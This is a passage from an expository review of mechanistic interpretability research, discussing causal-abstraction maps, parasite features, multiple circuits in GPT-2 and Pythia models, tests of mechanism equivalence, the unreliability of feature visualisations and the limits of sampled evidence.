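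Sutter and colleagues also showed that flexible maps can do this in practice. The models' task was to name the person who receives a gift. The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using reversible neural networks as maps. Models with random weights cannot do the task, but at every size the swaps in them gave the predicted answer 100% of the time.

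Rotations were more discriminating. In the largest of these models, their success rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. In a much smaller network, which judged whether two pairs of objects were both "same" pairs or both "different" pairs, rotations found the intermediate results much less reliably in the third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible maps showed no such difference between layers.

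The flexible maps failed one test, in which the sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. Their low success rate suggests that they had memorised details of their training examples.

Sutter and colleagues argue that a linear map may miss information that the network stores in some other form, but that an unrestricted map makes the test meaningless. They recommend linear maps only when there is some reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly.

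### Linear maps can also mislead

Even linear maps can find things that the network doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. Suppose a language model is choosing the verb after "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter". In one of its layers, a quantity d records the subject's gender, and a separate quantity s controls the verb, which is plural if s is positive. The two sentences might have these values:

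man: d = −1, s = −½
woman: d = 1, s = −½

The model correctly chooses "is" both times and makes no use of d. Now rotate the two quantities by 45 degrees:

p = (d + s)/√2
q = (d − s)/√2

If we give the "man" sentence the value of p from the "woman" sentence, leave q alone, and convert back, s becomes ½ and the model chooses "are". The model doesn't make verbs plural after feminine subjects, but the swap makes it seem to, because the rotation has combined a quantity that differs between the sentences with one that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

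They found this false gender rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Rotations alone had some effect, but adding a linear map that could stretch and mix two of the rotated coordinates made it much stronger. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

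No researcher would propose that rule about gender, so finding it does little harm. The other main example is more plausible. People carry a 1 from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. If a model also stores whether to carry, replacing its stored value for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a value in Llama 3.1-8B using rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, the swaps worked well.

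To find out what the map captured, the researchers plotted how the model's answer changed as they varied the map's two coordinates. Problems that need a carry and those that don't formed separate groups along one diagonal. But the answer changed only along the other diagonal, and both groups lay in the region where it stayed correct. The researchers could also use the difference between the groups to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

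Removing both coordinates from the model lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The same kind of plot looked different for a rule the model does follow, using a plural verb after a plural subject. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region where it produces plural ones. Plotting two internal coordinates therefore showed a difference that the success rate of the swaps did not.

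### Asking for predictions

Another reply to the 2025 theorem is to require more of an explanation than successful swaps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested situations.

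The paper gives the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to decide whether the pairs match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. One possible explanation is that the child first compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. A map that treats every listed input as a special case gives us no prediction about the arrows.

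Explanations of real language models can pass a test of this kind. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct, in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has formed the intermediate values it needs according to the explanation. The other predicts correctness directly from those values. Both did better than methods based on features with no established causal role when the input was of an unfamiliar kind, such as a price in Turkish lira given to a model that has learned to check whether a price lies between two numbers.

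These results are evidence that the network uses particular intermediate values, but they don't establish every step of an explanation, because two explanations that share an intermediate value and differ elsewhere could predict the same successes and failures.

### Different circuits in one model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for several that do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 for the task of naming the recipient. Their program searched for a small set of connections that does the task when every other connection passes on zero. They then reran it with a penalty for reusing connections it had already chosen.

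Two of the resulting sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Each ranked the right name higher in every test sentence, but they had only 96 connections in common. As the researchers collected 20 such sets, the number of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking. They also found a set of three connections that did the task. When they ruled out any one of the three, the program still found another good set.

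Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally, but one of their results is a reason for caution. When they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, the model preferred the right name only 46.2% of the time. The model still had 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second set, which had done the task perfectly on its own. Either the 96 missing connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second set. In either case, the second set's success in isolation doesn't show that the whole model relies on it.

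Circuits can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They made sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran a search program three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

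The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. This might suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways, but further tests gave no reliable evidence of that:

- Connections that the program had found in only one band also improved performance in the others.
- A core shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
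- Activations from one band could replace those from another.

Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute this to how the program removes connections. It removes them one at a time, and it can often remove any one of several because the others make up for the loss. Small details of the input then determine which connections it keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six networks that used different components for the two tasks, the tests detected the difference. In the copying study, however, the tests could easily have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

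A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. A circuit can therefore look sufficient because of connections that don't appear in its diagram.

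### Testing whether two networks work the same way

If several descriptions can fit one mechanism, researchers need a way to decide when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They turn this into a test that doesn't require stating either explanation.

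The test starts by making a variant of each network. The researchers alter components outside the network's circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then ask whether the network's hidden activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The measure of similarity is how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. They make this comparison once for each network, repeat the procedure n times, and calculate

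congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times that a network's own variant was at least as close. If the two networks work the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

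They also compared language models on the task of naming the recipient. The average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average between the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

The method has some of the problems it is meant to solve. It needs a circuit to decide which components to alter, and a search program may find many circuits. It also treats similar activations as evidence of similar algorithms, but Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks showed that this similarity can depend on information a network carries without using. So two networks with the same algorithm could get a low score.

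### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation is another way to study the internals of an image classifier. A program starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit. If the result is full of fur and pointed ears, a researcher might conclude that the unit detects cats.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these pictures can mislead. They altered the classifier Inception-V1 so that a unit's visualisation could show almost anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because the visualisations don't look like photographs, so a network can respond to the two differently. In another classifier, ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units in a layer nearly identical visualisations without changing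 its accuracy. Anyone who inspects a network that somebody else has trained therefore can't rely on the pictures alone.

The researchers also looked for problems in unaltered networks. In Inception-V1, they compared the activations produced by visualisations of a class with those produced by photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of crocodiles produced activations no more similar to those from crocodile visualisations than to those from photographs of flowers or dogs. Activations from photographs and visualisations of the same class became more similar only in the later layers. The visualisations may therefore reflect paths through the network that photographs hardly activate.

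In three ordinary ResNets, between 0.2% and 0.7% of the channels (filters that the network applies across the whole image) stayed at zero for every training image, yet their visualisations looked as meaningful as those of other channels. Inception-V1 had no such channels, so they can't explain its results.

A simple example shows why a visualisation reveals so little about a unit. Let r be the distance between an image and some particular picture of a cat, and suppose two units have the activations

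max(0, 1 − r) and max(0, 1 − r/100)

Both units are most active for that picture, so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. But the first is active only for images within a distance of 1 of it, while the second is active for images up to 100 away. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that visualisations cannot reliably predict how a unit behaves unless we make strong assumptions about the network. They still consider visualisation useful and suggest training networks with a structure that makes it more reliable.

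Plots of addition features are less vulnerable to this problem because they cover every sum the explanation is about, rather than one artificial image chosen for its extreme effect.

### Explanations also depend on samples

Outside such small tasks, researchers can test an explanation on only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The share is even smaller for interventions, because each swap involves two inputs. The 10,000 addition problems, for example, form 100 million ordered pairs.

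A random sample can still support a limited claim. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the result for 1,000 prompts in a row. If its true error rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This conclusion applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and it assumes that the researcher chose the explanation before seeing the 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same prompts makes chance successes more likely, which is one reason that claims based on 100 prompts were often false near the threshold in the study by He and colleagues.

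The choice of prompts also affects which circuit researchers find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes searches in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits made up of the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects. A circuit found with an equal mixture of prompts from two tasks reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks, but a circuit found with prompts from only one of them did not. So if a researcher's prompts contain two kinds of problem that the model handles differently, the search may return one circuit that covers both, and its good score would not show that the model has a single mechanism.

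Circuits can also be consistent across examples of a task without being specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from three families. For a given task, the circuits for individual examples drew heavily on the same components, and removing these components did more damage than removing the same number at random. But component-level circuits for different tasks also overlapped substantially, because they consisted largely of the same blocks of ordinary hidden units. An accurate list of such blocks may therefore reveal little about how the model does a particular task.

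Some methods avoid sampling, but each has limitations. Trying every input works only when there are few of them, and even then many explanations can fit the results, as the exclusive-or networks show.

A researcher can also draw conclusions from a component's mathematical form. For example, the earlier argument that no single feature can detect a sum directly from two separate numbers holds for all numbers and weights, so it needs no test prompts. But such arguments more often show what a component cannot do than what it does.

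Reading the weights can fully explain what a simple component does. For example, the forty nonzero weights of the pattern detector in the second section show what it does for every input. This is much harder for a unit deep inside a language model, because its inputs come from many earlier steps, and a statement about every prompt would have to account for all of them. Researchers have tried to do this with compact proofs and verification programs, but so far the guarantees have been useful only for very small networks or single layers.
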